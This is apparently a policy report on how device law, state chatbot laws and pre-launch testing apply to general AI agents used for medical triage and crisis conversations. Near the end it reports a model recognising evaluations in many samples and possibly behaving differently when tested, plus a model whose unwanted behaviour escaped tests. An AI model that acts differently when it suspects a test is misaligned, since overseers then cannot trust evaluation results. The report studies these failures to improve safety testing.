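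In 2022 Epic overhauled the model. The health news site STAT reported that the company had changed the model's definition of when sepsis begins, made it rely less on doctors' orders for antibiotics, and begun advising hospitals to train it on their own data before use. Relying on those orders had been a flaw, since a doctor who orders antibiotics may already suspect sepsis. Local training should make the model fit each hospital better, but it also means that the 2021 figures don't describe the current version, and that a good result at one hospital is weaker evidence of how well the model works at another.

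Incident reports would probably never have exposed this failure. Staff saw an ordinary late diagnosis when the model missed a patient with sepsis, and they dismissed its false alarms. Wong and colleagues could find the pattern because the hospital had both the model's scores and the patients' later diagnoses. Even so, the study was published 20 months after the last hospital stay it covered.

A hospital that runs its own triage agent could repeat this check every week. When people use an agent at home, different organizations hold the conversations and the diagnoses. Hospitals could start linking the two with little effort by asking every patient who arrives late with a stroke or heart attack whether they had consulted an AI agent.

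## Does a repurposed agent ever reach the regulator?

Companies have to pass device review, report injuries and carry out studies the regulator orders only if their product is legally a medical device. A general-purpose agent can do the work of a medical device for years without legally being one, because no company has said it is intended for that work.

### How the medical purpose goes missing

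The clinic's chatbot shows how this happens:

1. An AI company sells access to a model that can discuss almost anything. It claims no medical purpose, so device law doesn't apply to the model.
2. The company's contract terms restrict medical uses, and the chat window carries a line such as "not a substitute for a doctor". Both suggest that the company intends no medical use.
3. The clinic sets the model up to answer questions about parking, and claims no medical purpose either.
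4. A visitor types that her father's speech is slurred. She is the first person to give the chatbot a medical purpose, and device law puts no duties on her.
5. The chatbot answers, and nobody has to tell a regulator about it.

A repurposed agent can escape regulatory review without anyone lying. The review *Large Language Models for Chatbot Health Advice Studies* describes a regulatory gap in which people use language models in medicine even though the models can fall outside device rules. *Evidence Synthesis of the Ethical and Legal Challenges of Generative Artificial Intelligence* reports that general-purpose models carry warnings against relying on them for clinical decisions, but the public increasingly does so anyway. MedTech Dive reported that a speaker at an FDA advisory meeting cited a study in which nearly a quarter of language model users had used one for mental health.

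FDA has good reason to judge a product by its purpose rather than its ability. If the ability to answer a medical question made a product a device, FDA would have to review search engines, and nobody could launch a general assistant without testing it on every illness. The rule also worked well for older products, such as blood glucose monitors, which could do little that their makers hadn't planned.

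FDA can look beyond the purpose a company states. OpenAI says that ChatGPT Health, which it introduced within ChatGPT in January 2026, is not intended for diagnosis or treatment. In *AI in Medicine*, a commentary from Harvard Law School's health policy centre, Martin and Peile argue that its intended use nevertheless includes diagnosing people from their symptoms and referring them to care, so FDA should intervene. *If a therapy bot walks like a duck* (2025) makes a similar case for treating language models that provide therapy-like functions as medical devices.

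These arguments are much stronger for a product with "Health" in its name than for a parking chatbot. They don't seem to have changed the FDA's practice. MedTech Dive still described commercial chatbots as outside the agency's purview after the August 2026 discussion paper.

### Two models told to stay within the rules

A deployer might try to keep its agent outside device law by instructing it not to act like a device. Weissman, Mankowitz and Kanter, researchers at the University of Pennsylvania and the University of Southern California, tested this on GPT-4 and Meta's Llama 3. In *Unregulated large language models produce medical device-like output* (2025), they concluded that both models readily gave device-like decision support across a range of scenarios. The figures below come from their 2024 preprint, *Large language model non-compliance with FDA guidance for clinical decision support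 devices*.

The researchers told each model that it was supporting clinicians in an outpatient office and had no FDA authorisation. They instructed it, in language based on FDA guidance, to support a professional's judgement without replacing or directing it. Their examples of what to avoid included giving specific diagnoses and treatment orders in emergencies. Each model then received three requests in turn: a question about preventive care, an emergency, and a plea from a "desperate intern" who didn't know what to do. The emergencies were cardiac arrest, sepsis, a severe allergic reaction, a stroke and an opioid overdose. The researchers ran each of these five scenarios five times, so every model gave 25 answers to each type of request.

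| Request | GPT-4: device-like answers | Llama 3: device-like answers |
|---|---|---|
| Preventive care | 0% | 0% |
| Emergency | 100% | 52% |
| Plea from the intern | 80% | 36% |

The zero for Llama 3 covers only its final answers. In four of its 25 replies about preventive care, the model first displayed device-like advice and then replaced it with a refusal, so a quick reader could have seen the advice. The researchers meant the intern's plea as a way to break the rules, but it produced fewer device-like answers than the plain emergency request.

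Breaking the instructions was often helpful. GPT-4's advice for an opioid overdose included calling emergency services and giving naloxone, which a bystander could do. The researchers judged all the advice clinically appropriate, but that seems inconsistent with the preprint's list of selected advice, in which Llama 3 suggested aspirin for a stroke. Some strokes are caused by bleeding, which aspirin can make worse.

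Both models date from May 2024 and are several generations old, so the percentages are weak evidence about current agents. Newer models probably follow instructions more closely, and a deployer can add filters. But better obedience wouldn't remove the underlying problem. A chatbot that perfectly obeyed a clinic's instruction never to give medical directions would not tell the woman to call an ambulance for her father.

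Weissman and colleagues suggest that FDA may need a way to authorise software for general decision support rather than for one use at a time, though they note that nobody knows how best to establish the safety of such a broad product. They also point out that FDA has no category for software that advises bystanders.

### What FDA settled in January 2026

In 2016 Congress removed some software that advises clinicians from device law. FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026), a guidance document issued on 29 January, explains how the agency interprets the exemption. To qualify, software has to meet four conditions:

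- It does not analyse medical images or signals, such as a heart tracing.
- It works with medical information, such as symptoms or a test result.
- It gives recommendations to a health professional, without replacing or directing that person's judgement.
- It lets the professional check the basis for each recommendation, so that they need not rely mainly on the software.

A triage agent for the public fails the third condition because its user is not a professional. FDA says that software giving recommendations to patients or caregivers meets the definition of a device. A triage agent for nurses could easily fail the fourth condition, because FDA thinks a professional facing an urgent decision is unlikely to have time to check the software's reasoning. The agency also cites automation bias, people's tendency to rely too much on a machine's suggestion, which gets worse under time pressure.

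The guidance introduced some leniency for clinicians' software. If only one recommendation is clinically appropriate and the software meets the other conditions, FDA does not intend to enforce device requirements. Its examples show how strongly urgency affects the outcome:

| FDA does not intend to enforce device rules | FDA would still regulate a close variant |
|---|---|
| Predicts a patient's future risk of heart and blood vessel events | Predicts such an event within the next 24 hours |
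| Recommends a care pathway for chronic low back pain | Recommends a pathway for acute back pain after an injury |
| Estimates the risk of death 90 days and one year after a lung transplant | Predicts death in hospital from near real-time measurements, to guide immediate action |

The examples of devices in FDA's guidance also include an algorithm that indicates whether to transfer a stroke patient to a major centre, and software that alerts clinicians to a stroke or sepsis. The second description seems to fit the Epic sepsis model, which hospitals adopted without prior FDA review. The guidance isn't binding, and a product that clearly matches one of its examples still reaches FDA only if its maker applies or the agency looks for it.

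A separate guidance document, FDA's *General Wellness* (2026), replaced a 2019 version on 6 January. It covers low-risk products for purposes such as relaxation, stress management and mental acuity. The best-known change is for wearable devices. According to a law firm's summary, Cooley's *FDA Opens Aperture for Wearables in Latest General Wellness Guidance* (2026), non-invasive products may now estimate values such as blood pressure without FDA enforcing device rules, as long as the results are used only for wellness and do not guide medical care. The product also must not pose a safety risk or replace an authorised device.

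A triage agent couldn't meet those conditions, but the maker of a companion chatbot sold for stress relief might claim that it is a wellness product. The chatbot could then end up talking to someone who is suicidal, much as the student in the earlier example moved from insomnia to thoughts of death. FDA could argue that an app likely to have such conversations is not low-risk, but it would first have to learn what people were telling the app.

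The January documents are therefore strict about a triage agent whose maker declares its purpose, but do little about one whose maker doesn't. Covington notes that FDA acknowledges in the August discussion paper that some, or even all, of the generative AI functions now spreading in health care may be outside the focus of its device oversight. The paper also says some agents that can plan and carry out tasks by themselves may not be subject to device regulation.

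Suzanne Levy Friedman, a lawyer, told MedTech Dive that most generative AI tools on the market were "dancing around the FDA-regulated space". She said many companies were keeping to functions such as administrative work until FDA clarifies its requirements. "No one really wants to be the guinea pig," she said. In 2024, for example, the glucose sensor maker Dexcom added generative AI that gives users personalised wellness recommendations, and said that this needed no submission to FDA.

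### Woebot closes, and general chatbots carry on

Woebot was a narrow chatbot that led people through exercises from cognitive behavioural therapy, using replies its staff had written in advance. The company shut the app down on 30 June 2025. Its founder, the psychologist Alison Darcy, told STAT that this was largely because of the cost and difficulty of meeting FDA's requirements for authorisation. She also said AI was moving faster than the regulators.

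People could still discuss depression with general chatbots, whose makers had not asked FDA to authorise them as treatment. Someone who lost access to Woebot, whose replies were all written by people, could switch to a chatbot that generated new replies each time. An expensive approval process can therefore reduce safety if it applies only to companies that seek approval.

However, one founder's explanation is weak evidence. A founder may prefer to blame a regulator rather than the business, and general chatbots were competing for the same users by then. Scripted replies also have limits, because writers can't prepare one for everything a distressed person might say. Woebot's closure therefore doesn't show that FDA required too much. Setting some requirements for general chatbots would be as reasonable a response as requiring less of products like Woebot.

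### What FDA cleared when it cleared UpDoc

UpDoc, by contrast, declared a medical purpose. The FDA cleared its software on 23 December 2025, less than three months after UpDoc applied, to give insulin instructions to adults with type 2 diabetes (FDA, 2025). A clinician has to prescribe the software and sets each patient's treatment plan in it. Patients then report their blood sugar, meals, doses and symptoms by typing, chatting or speaking, and the software uses the clinician's plan to calculate the next dose.

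The company used the 510(k) route, comparing UpDoc with an older dose calculator called d-Nav. It submitted tests of the software, its security and whether people could use it safely, but no clinical study. FDA also authorised a plan for later changes. According to FDA's *510(k) Substantial Equivalence Determination Decision Summary*, every change under the plan must keep the dosing logic "deterministic", meaning the same inputs always give the same dose.

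Reports conflict on whether UpDoc is the first cleared device with generative AI. In June 2026, UpDoc (2026) announced FDA clearance for the first medical software to use "patient-facing large language models". Later that year, a spokesperson for the US health department told MedTech Dive that FDA had authorised more than 1,500 devices with an AI component, but none enabled by generative AI.

At the time of the announcement, Innolitics was unsure whether the company meant the December clearance or a newer one (*First FDA-Cleared AI Agent and LLM Enabled Device Confirmed*, 2026). The law firms McGuireWoods and Steptoe, in *The Weekly Inference*, both connect the announcement to the December clearance. Steptoe describes a language model that handles the conversation while a fixed algorithm calculates the dose.

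FDA's clearance letter and the two summaries of the application list a "Conversation Service" called UpDoc Agent as part of the device, and describe the voice and chat functions as a difference from d-Nav. They don't mention a language model or generative AI. The records therefore show that FDA cleared a dose calculator that patients can talk to, but not what runs the conversation or whether FDA tested a language model. If UpDoc's account of its technology is right, the two statements may differ because the department counts a device as generative only when generative AI does the regulated work, though the spokesperson gave no definition.

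A language model could still cause harm in such a product without choosing the dose. Innolitics thinks the main danger is that the model might extract the wrong facts from the conversation. If a patient says her blood sugar was 115 and the model records 150, even a calculator that works correctly will base the dose on the wrong number.

UpDoc also does a little triage. If a patient reports a symptom that the clinician's plan doesn't cover, the software locks and tells the patient to seek medical attention. This is safe for an insulin app because most conversations are about blood sugar. A general triage agent could not do the same, because nearly every conversation would begin with a symptom outside the plan and end with a referral. Innolitics thinks triage without fixed escalation rules is a poor fit for this kind of clearance and might need the De Novo route or more clinical evidence.

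### In Europe, changing the purpose can change who is responsible

Under Article 25 of the EU's AI Act, an organisation becomes the legal provider of a high-risk system if it changes the intended purpose of an existing AI system, including a general-purpose one, in a way that makes it high-risk. The high-risk uses listed in Annex III include triaging emergency patients and ranking emergency calls. A hospital that used a general chatbot to triage emergency patients would therefore take on a provider's duties, such as managing risks, keeping technical documentation and monitoring the system in use.

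This would work well for the hospital, which has openly chosen a new purpose, but less well for the clinic. The Act defines intended purpose by what the provider states in its instructions, sales material and technical documents. The clinic has changed none of these, and its visitors don't become providers by asking about symptoms. Annex III also has no entry for crisis conversations, so a general chatbot that a charity uses to answer suicidal students would not become high-risk for that reason alone.

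Even for the hospital, Article 25 doesn't require outside approval. The provider of a triage system under Annex III checks its own compliance with the Act. A notified body would review the agent only if it was also a medical device in class IIa or above, which a declared triage agent could well be. If the Commission's proposed postponement takes effect, the hospital will also have few obligations under this part of the Act until the new date.

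Article 25 also requires the original provider to cooperate with the new provider and share the information it needs. That duty doesn't apply if the original provider has clearly prohibited turning its system into a high-risk one. An AI company's contractual ban on clinical use could therefore leave the hospital responsible for a model it can't inspect, with no right to the developer's help. The ban might still discourage a cautious hospital from using the model clinically at all.

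Device law requires a maker that does declare a medical purpose to identify, estimate, reduce and keep monitoring its product's risks. *Walking Backward to Ensure Risk Management of Large Language Models in Medicine* argues that a general model's wide abilities conflict with this approach, even after a company adapts it to one medical task. A maker can list what might go wrong when an agent discusses chest pain, but the same agent can also discuss drug doses, diets and grief.

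### "You may have this disease"

At another AI Airlock workshop, on 5 February 2026, British participants considered the boundary between wellness advice and medicine. The MHRA's *Insights from the AI Airlock Phase 2 Simulation Workshop* describes two real products built on language models. Nu is a health coach from the digital health company Numan, which presents it as a wellness tool and wants it to explain users' blood test results. TORTUS listens to consultations and drafts clinical notes, and its maker has declared it a class I device.

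Participants thought Nu would come close to being a medical device once it began interpreting an individual's medical data to manage, diagnose or treat a condition. They felt context could matter as much as content. A suggestion to walk 10,000 steps is usually lifestyle advice, but they felt it could be medical advice for someone taking obesity medication. They also thought a product's actual function and risks should ultimately decide whether it is a device, and that a stated intention or disclaimer was not enough.

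Participants were less convincing on wording. They saw "You have this disease" as medical advice but "You may have this disease" as leaving the decision to the user. This distinction could be dangerous in triage. "This may just be tiredness" leaves the decision to the woman whose father is slurring his speech, but it could still keep him at home. FDA's August paper looks at how specific and personal the advice is, an approach that would be harder to avoid by adding "may".

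Workshop participants also noted that if regulated products refuse to go beyond their tested purpose, users may turn to general chatbots that answer everything. They strongly recommended that unregulated language models stop giving medical advice. That would protect regulated products and some patients, but a complete refusal would also remove emergency warnings. The MHRA doesn't currently monitor whether general chatbots follow any such restriction, because UK device law doesn't require monitoring of products that aren't devices.

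Two smaller proposals might help a regulator find repurposed agents. Workshop participants suggested a way to report products used outside their stated purpose, with clinicians and the health service acting as "smoke detectors" because lay users may not notice the change. They also proposed that makers of borderline products publish a "disqualification statement" explaining why their product isn't a device and how they stop it from becoming one. The clinic could easily have written a statement saying that its agent was for parking questions, but having to explain how it would prevent medical answers might have led someone to test for them. The MHRA could not enforce such statements, and the workshop's conclusions are not MHRA policy.

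### State laws that don't wait for FDA

Four US states passed laws on mental health or companion chatbots in 2025: Illinois's Wellness and Oversight for Psychological Resources Act, Nevada's Assembly Bill 406, Utah's House Bill 452 and California's Senate Bill 243. All four set rules that apply before anyone is hurt, but none requires a company to prove to the state that its chatbot is safe before launch.

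| State | Which chatbots | Rules before harm | Consequences afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Illinois | Those offered as therapy | Only licensed professionals may provide therapy, and they may not hand therapeutic conversations to AI | Fines of up to $10,000 per violation |
| Nevada | Those programmed to provide professional mental health care, or presented as able to | Companies may not offer them | Fines of up to $15,000 per violation |
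| Utah | Those that a company presents as able to help with mental health conditions, or that a reasonable person would believe can | The chatbot must disclose that it is AI, and the law limits advertising and the sale of users' data | Fines, with a possible defence for companies that filed and followed a safety policy |
| California | Companions able to meet a user's social needs | The operator needs a protocol for suicidal users, including referral to crisis services | Injured users can sue |

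The bans in Illinois and Nevada are the strictest, but they depend largely on what a company offers or claims. A general assistant that never calls itself a therapist may avoid them, just as it avoids device law. An Illinois company that carefully built a therapy chatbot could not get it approved even with good evidence, because the law has no approval process.

Utah and California come closer to closing the gap, because their laws can cover a product based on what people would believe about it or what it can do. California's requirement suits general companions particularly well, because it applies whether or not the operator expected a suicidal user. From July 2027, operators must also report each year how often they referred users to crisis services. This count won't include suicidal users whom the chatbot failed to recognise, but a service with millions of users and almost no referrals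 would deserve a closer look.

None of the four laws covers advice about a possible stroke. They probably wouldn't apply to the clinic's chatbot at all, since nobody offers it as a therapist and California exempts bots that businesses use only for customer service.

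## Can tests before deployment find triage and crisis failures?

Approval in advance protects patients only if tests can find an agent's dangerous mistakes before users do. Researchers have run many such tests on chatbots, mostly after their public release. The results show which failures a reviewer could have found before release.

### ChatGPT Health, two days after launch

OpenAI launched ChatGPT Health on 7 January 2026. *ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations* (Ramaswamy, Tyagi and colleagues, 2026) analysed 960 answers collected through ChatGPT Health's ordinary website from 9 to 11 January. Clinicians had written 30 scenarios in two versions each, one with only symptoms and history and the other with added findings such as blood results. The researchers then made 16 variants of each of these 60 cases by changing the patient's race and sex, adding obstacles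 to getting care, or adding a comment such as "My friend said it's nothing serious".

ChatGPT Health had to choose one of four levels of urgency. Three physicians had already set the correct answers. For half of the vignettes they accepted only one level, with these results:

| Correct level | Answers | Wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Stay at home | 128 | 65% |
| See a doctor within weeks | 128 | 7% |
| See a doctor within 24 to 48 hours | 160 | 23% |
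| Go to the emergency department now | 64 | 52% |

The widely reported 52 per cent figure comes from four vignettes about asthma attacks and diabetic ketoacidosis, a dangerous build-up of acid in the blood. Asthma accounted for 28 of the 33 errors. In a separate test of four textbook emergencies, including stroke, none of ChatGPT Health's 128 answers under-triaged the patient. The system seems to have done worse when the danger lay in how the illness might progress. In one asthma case, it identified an early sign of failing breathing but discounted it because the patient could still speak in full sentences.

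ChatGPT Health can show a banner that links to 988, the US suicide and crisis line, but the banner appeared for only four of the 14 vignettes about suicidal thoughts that Ramaswamy and colleagues tested. It appeared more reliably for a patient with no method in mind than for patients who had one, although having a method usually means more danger. For one 27-year-old who mentioned a method, the banner appeared all 16 times when the message described only symptoms, and never when it also included normal blood results. The written answers still advised seeing someone within 24 to 48 hours, which the physicians had accepted, so the fault was in the banner.

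A reviewer could have found all this before launch. The test took three days and needed no special access, and OpenAI's health benchmark already covered emergency triage. But a reviewer who wrote only one version of the 27-year-old's case would have seen the banner work every time or fail every time, and would have missed the effect of the blood results.

Ramaswamy and colleagues suggested that consumer health AI may need safety evaluation before sale, as medical devices do. An OpenAI spokesperson disputed the findings, telling Healthcare Brew (2026) that the study's design "does not reflect how health conversations in ChatGPT typically unfold". The study required ChatGPT to choose one of four options, whereas it normally answers in prose and can ask questions.

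### The answer format can change the score

OpenAI's objection is partly right. Fraile Navarro, Sheng and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation format, not only model capability, shapes measured triage failure*, gave the same 60 vignettes to six models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. They did not test ChatGPT Health itself. They varied whether the message kept its original clinical wording or sounded like a patient, and whether the model had to pick a letter or could answer freely. Two of the six models then converted all the free answers to the four levels. On the four emergency vignettes, the under-triage rates were:

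| | Model picks a letter | Model answers freely |
|---|---|---|
| Original wording | 17% | 35% |
| Patient's wording | 21% | 50% |

Free answers looked worse, contrary to what OpenAI's reply might suggest. But every under-triaged answer in the bottom right-hand cell told the patient to be seen soon, usually the same day, and the scoring put that advice in the "24 to 48 hours" category. For ketoacidosis without blood results, the models typically told the patient to check their glucose and ketones at once, be seen that day, and go to the emergency department if the readings were high or they couldn't check. A physician who reviewed two of these emergency answers rated both as safe, and also doubted that the asthma case had to count as an emergency.

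In an earlier experiment with a different asthma case, the answer format had the opposite effect. Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro never chose the emergency option in 25 attempts when it had to pick a letter, but recommended emergency care in all 25 attempts when it answered in its own words. Neither format is reliably stricter, so a company allowed to choose the format could pick the one that makes its model look better. A regulator would need to fix the format and the scoring rules before seeing any results.

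Other tests of 2026 models also found fairly frequent errors. *Clinical accuracy, safety, triage, and test-retest consistency of general-purpose large language models* studied questions about breathing problems. ChatGPT-5.5 under-triaged 4 of 50 high-risk cases, compared with 8 for Gemini 3.5 Flash and 11 for Grok 4.1. These rates are much lower than 52 per cent, but the cases were different, so the difference doesn't measure progress since January.

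In the study by Fraile Navarro and colleagues, 60 per cent of the free-text answers gave advice that depended on something the patient had yet to check or report. A test that ends after one answer can't show whether the patient would check or report it. They recommend scripting the patient's replies in advance, so that a model can ask its questions before anyone scores its advice. A reviewer could do this before launch with few resources, but the script would still come from someone who knows which symptoms matter.

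### What happened when ordinary people asked

Bean, Payne and colleagues (2026), in *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, used human participants instead of a script. They recruited 1,298 British adults and asked each to imagine being at home in up to two of ten medical scenarios written by doctors. Participants said which conditions they suspected and where they would seek care, on a five-point scale from self-care to an ambulance. The researchers randomly assigned them to use GPT-4o, Llama 3, Command R+ or whatever they would normally use, which was mostly a search engine or a trusted website.

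The models did well at naming conditions when they received the full scenario directly. Much of that success disappeared once a person was involved:

| | A relevant condition named |
|---|---|
| Model alone, given the full scenario | 95% of answers |
| Model, while talking to a participant | 66–73% of conversations |
| Participant, in the final answer | Under 35% of answers |

Some of the loss came from what people left out. In a sample of 30 conversations, 16 began with a message that lacked necessary information, and the user mentioned more symptoms later in only seven of those. Small differences in wording also changed the advice. Two people described a bleed around the brain in very similar messages, but the model's advice was to seek emergency care in one case and to lie down in a dark room in the other.

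More of the loss came afterwards, when participants were poor at picking out the correct conditions from the models' suggestions. The models suggested about two conditions per conversation, and only a third of the suggestions were correct. People in the control group had 1.76 times the odds of naming a relevant condition compared with those who used the models.

The gap was smaller for triage. The models alone chose the right place to seek care 56 per cent of the time, while the people using them did so at most 44 per cent of the time, about the same as the control group. Triage with the models was therefore not measurably worse than with an internet search, but anyone who had approved them on the scores they achieved alone would have expected it to be better.

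A test without users measures only the first row of the table. Suppose a company improves its model until it names a relevant condition in every written scenario. If the same proportion of answers is still lost in conversation, the participants' success rate would rise only from about 35 per cent to 36 or 37 per cent.

Simulated patients' scores didn't predict which scenarios real people would find hard. Bean and colleagues had a language model play each participant, and these simulated patients named a relevant condition 61 per cent of the time. In 26 of 30 combinations of model and scenario, they chose the right place to seek care either every time or never, whereas real people's choices varied. A program given the whole scenario probably reports the symptoms more completely than a worried person does.

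The trial is a limited guide to current agents because its three models date from 2024, and newer ones may ask better questions. The participants were also not ill or frightened, and someone with real chest pain might describe it more or less carefully. But medical knowledge was not the main obstacle even in 2024, so better knowledge alone is unlikely to have removed the gap.

A reviewer could demand a trial like this before launch. Bean and colleagues collected their data in less than eight weeks and paid participants £2.25 each, or roughly £3,000 in total. Staff and doctors' time would add to that, but the total would still be tiny compared with the $24 million that device makers reported as the average cost of a 510(k) product. But few researchers have tested triage tools on patients. *Patient safety and health equity of AI-enabled triage tools in primary care*, a systematic review, found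 four eligible studies, all of tools that followed fixed rules. *Agentic AI in medicine* (Fan, Tong and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 557 studies of medical agents and found that most of the evidence came from benchmarks, simulations, old records and small expert panels.

### Therapy chatbots and indirect warnings

Unlike a triage patient who omits a symptom by accident, someone in a crisis may hide the danger on purpose. In *Expressing stigma and inappropriate responses prevents LLMs from safely replacing mental health providers*, Moore, Grabb and colleagues (2025) tested whether chatbots could recognise indirect signs. A psychiatrist on the team wrote two messages for each of five symptoms, including suicidal thoughts and delusions. In one, a user who has just lost a job asks which bridges in the city are tall, and a safe reply would not list them.

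The general models, which included GPT-4o, responded appropriately to the suicidal messages about 80 per cent of the time. GPT-4o sometimes expressed sympathy and recommended professional help, but then named bridges anyway. Across all the symptoms, 16 human therapists responded appropriately 93 per cent of the time, and the commercial therapy chatbots tested did so about half the time. Each commercial chatbot answered only ten questions, too few to rank them, but some failed on messages that a psychiatrist could write in an afternoon. The researchers typed the questions by hand, and the companies could have done the same before launch.

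Other researchers have used 30 questions about suicide, which 13 mental health clinicians graded by how risky it would be to answer them directly. The questions range from national statistics to requests that could help someone attempt suicide. *Are artificial intelligence chatbots safe for suicide risk assessment?*, a 2026 review, reports that chatbots tended to respond adequately when the risk was very low or very high and to fail in between.

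In *Suicide-Related Responses From AI Chatbots Through Application Programming Interfaces and Consumer-Facing Apps*, Cantor, Huang and colleagues (2026) put these questions to five models, 100 times each, through both the company's own app and the API that deployers build on.

| Clinicians' risk rating | Direct answers in the app | Direct answers through the API |
|---|---|---|
| High | 48% | 80% |
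| Very high | 5% | 25% |

A charity could therefore have tried a company's app, liked its caution, built a crisis agent on the same model and launched something much less cautious. Cantor and colleagues gave the models no instructions through the API, so a careful deployer would probably get results somewhere between the two columns. The finding strengthens the case for testing the finished product, which a reviewer could do with this test in a few hours.

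Refusing a question isn't always safer than answering it directly. In *Beyond Simulations*, Stamatis, Meyerhoff and colleagues (2026) found that Ash, a mental health chatbot, directly answered 11 per cent of the 30 questions, compared with 54 to 68 per cent for three versions of GPT-5. Most of the researchers work for Ash's maker. But Ash also answered only 5 per cent of the lowest-risk questions, such as how many people die by suicide each year. A regulator that rewarded refusals would favour agents that don't answer even low-risk questions from a worried parent.

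The same study shows how quickly a test can become too easy. Every model scored close to 100 per cent on two of the four published tests that Stamatis and colleagues repeated, so those tests could no longer separate a good crisis agent from a mediocre one. Harder tests can still separate them. *Large language models for late-life depression* assessed whether chatbot replies to older people in crisis contained everything they should. ChatGPT's replies were complete in 12 of 30 cases, Gemini's in 8 and those of Doubao, a Chinese chatbot, in 4.

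### When the conversation goes on for hours

*AI chatbots and youth suicide risk*, another 2026 review, notes that most studies of this kind score a single reply to a scripted message. Such tests can miss a serious weakness that OpenAI acknowledged in August 2025, after a lawsuit over a teenager's suicide. The company wrote that in a long exchange "parts of the model's safety training may degrade". The news report *After teen suicide, OpenAI claims it is “helping people when they need it most”* quotes the company's example, in which ChatGPT correctly suggests a hotline when someone first mentions suicide, but many messages later gives an answer that breaks its own rules.

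By contrast, Moore and colleagues found that models did slightly better when the test messages were placed inside real therapy transcripts, after 50, 100 or more turns, than without the transcripts. But a human therapist had conducted those sessions. A chatbot that has spent three hours agreeing with a user is also responding to its own earlier replies, which may make it more likely to agree again.

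To test for that, a reviewer needs a user who keeps talking and responds to the agent. VERA-MH, an open-source test described in *AI Chatbot Suicide Risk Detection and Response*, uses simulated users and rates whether a chatbot notices possible risk, asks about it, guides the person to human help, stays supportive and recognises its own limits. Such a test could run for hundreds of messages before launch. The Oxford results are a reason for caution about simulated users, though they may not be equally misleading in both roles.

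A reviewer can't easily replace the simulated users with real ones, as Bean and colleagues did for triage. It would be unethical to leave suicidal people alone with an unproven agent, so actors are the nearest substitute. Moore and colleagues knew of only one randomised trial of a language model as therapist. It had screened out people with active suicidal thoughts, and clinicians had read every message the chatbot sent. Those precautions protected the participants, but because of them the trial provided little evidence of how the chatbot would handle a crisis alone.

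OpenAI has since reported progress on long conversations. OpenAI's *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (2026) announced an update in May to help ChatGPT notice risk that emerges gradually. According to Quantum Zeitgeist's *OpenAI Improves ChatGPT to Recognize Harmful Intent Over Time*, safe responses by GPT-5.5 Instant improved by 39 per cent in suicide and self-harm cases. That could mean a rise from 20 to 28 per cent or from 70 to 97 per cent, and a regulator would need to know which. In September OpenAI reported that GPT-6 Astra responded more safely than the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol in severe cases where the danger came from the context rather than an explicit request.

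### Models that change, and models that notice

Even a good test's results apply only to the version tested. OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* (2025) describes an update to ChatGPT's default model on 3 October 2025, less than two months after the release of the version it replaced. OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT responses in sensitive conversations* reports that, on more than 1,000 difficult mental health conversations, the share of replies that met the company's standards rose from 27 to 92 per cent. OpenAI wrote the test, scored it automatically and chose hard cases, so neither figure is a rate for ordinary users. But the improvement was large, and a regulator relying on August's results would have had badly outdated information by October.

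The August score also shows that developers may not have a test ready before release, even when one is possible. OpenAI could have run these conversations before it released GPT-5, but it was still developing better benchmarks for emotional distress at the time.

Later versions can also be worse. Stamatis and colleagues asked three successive models for harmful content about self-harm and suicide. GPT-5 supplied it 12 per cent of the time, GPT-5.1 44 per cent and GPT-5.2 29 per cent. Their employer competes with OpenAI for some of the same users, but they were repeating a test that others had published. A deployer that tested GPT-5 and then moved to GPT-5.1 without retesting would have missed the increase. Repeating a set of written questions takes hours, but repeating the Oxford trial for every new version would take most of the time until the next version came out.

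A second, newer limit is that a model may recognise that it is being tested and behave differently from how it would with a real user. The news site Forkast reported that Apollo Research, an organisation that tests AI models for dangerous behaviour, found signs of such recognition in 41 per cent of GPT-6 Astra's samples when the model was set to reason at length. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) warns that an absence of observed failures doesn't establish reliability, and that readers should take the model's awareness of evaluations into account.

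Apollo's figure doesn't show how often GPT-6 Astra would recognise a medical test, or whether that would change its advice. Some medical tests are easy to recognise because they list laboratory values with reference ranges and ask for an answer from A to D, which few patients with chest pain would do. A reviewer could make a test harder to spot by using real patients' messages, with their consent and with their names removed. A model that was more careful with tests it recognised than with patients would still score higher on those tests than it deserved.

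### Sorting the failures

Most of the failures in these studies could have come to light before launch, but they would have needed different tests:

| What would show it | Failures |
|---|---|
| Written vignettes or questions | An asthma attack rated as able to wait; a crisis banner that disappears when blood results are normal; a list of bridges for someone who may be suicidal; weaker safeguards through the API |
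| Simulated users or actors | An agent that doesn't ask about a missing symptom; safeguards that weaken after many messages |
| Real users | People who leave out the symptom that matters; people who receive good advice and don't follow it |
| No test before launch | Errors that a later model introduces; triage by an agent that nobody declared; dangers expressed in ways that no tester thought of |

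Written tests would have caught many failures, including those that drew the most attention in 2026, and they are cheap enough that cost is not a good reason to skip them. But even when looking for the kinds of failures they are suited to find, test writers must think to vary the right detail, and detecting a rare failure requires far more cases than most of these studies used.

The boundary between the second and third rows is less certain. Simulated patients built from thousands of real conversations, including their omissions and changes of subject, might predict results with real users much better than those in the Oxford trial did. A regulator could check this by testing the same agent with simulated patients and real users. If the simulation predicted well, the regulator could use it to test later versions of the agent.

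Better tests would remove some cases from the last row, but not all of them. Stamatis and colleagues describe a user who had invented a private code of symbols and colours for self-harm. A separate safety filter missed the code, although the chatbot interpreted it correctly. Testers can now add coded messages, but the next person's code will be different. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that its tests had also missed unwanted behaviour in a model designed to work alone for long periods. The behaviour appeared during limited internal use. The company paused access, wrote new tests based on what it had seen, and strengthened the model before restoring access.

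The clinic's chatbot belongs in the last row for a simpler reason. A reviewer would have tested it on questions about parking, not strokes. A short test with written stroke cases might have shown whether it could recognise them reliably, as ChatGPT Health did.

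## Can monitoring of live conversations find the failures?

Once the clinic's parking chatbot is live, the company that hosts the model could in principle notice the first visitor who describes a stroke. It has to detect both whether a user is in danger and whether the agent has answered badly, which don't always go together. A suicidal student may get an excellent reply, and a man having a heart attack may calmly ask about antacids and get a terrible one.

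### From a flagged message to a person who can help

OpenAI has described its monitoring in several documents, which together give roughly this sequence:

1. Classifiers, programs that sort content into categories, score what users type or upload. OpenAI (2025) says that its classifiers assess text, images and audio in real time. By April 2026 OpenAI was also using reasoning models and blocklists, among other tools.
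2. The system can act by itself, for example by blocking a reply that breaks the company's safety rules or by passing a sensitive conversation to a safer model.
3. Trained staff read flagged conversations, together with the surrounding messages and the account's earlier behaviour, because a program may miss the user's intent.
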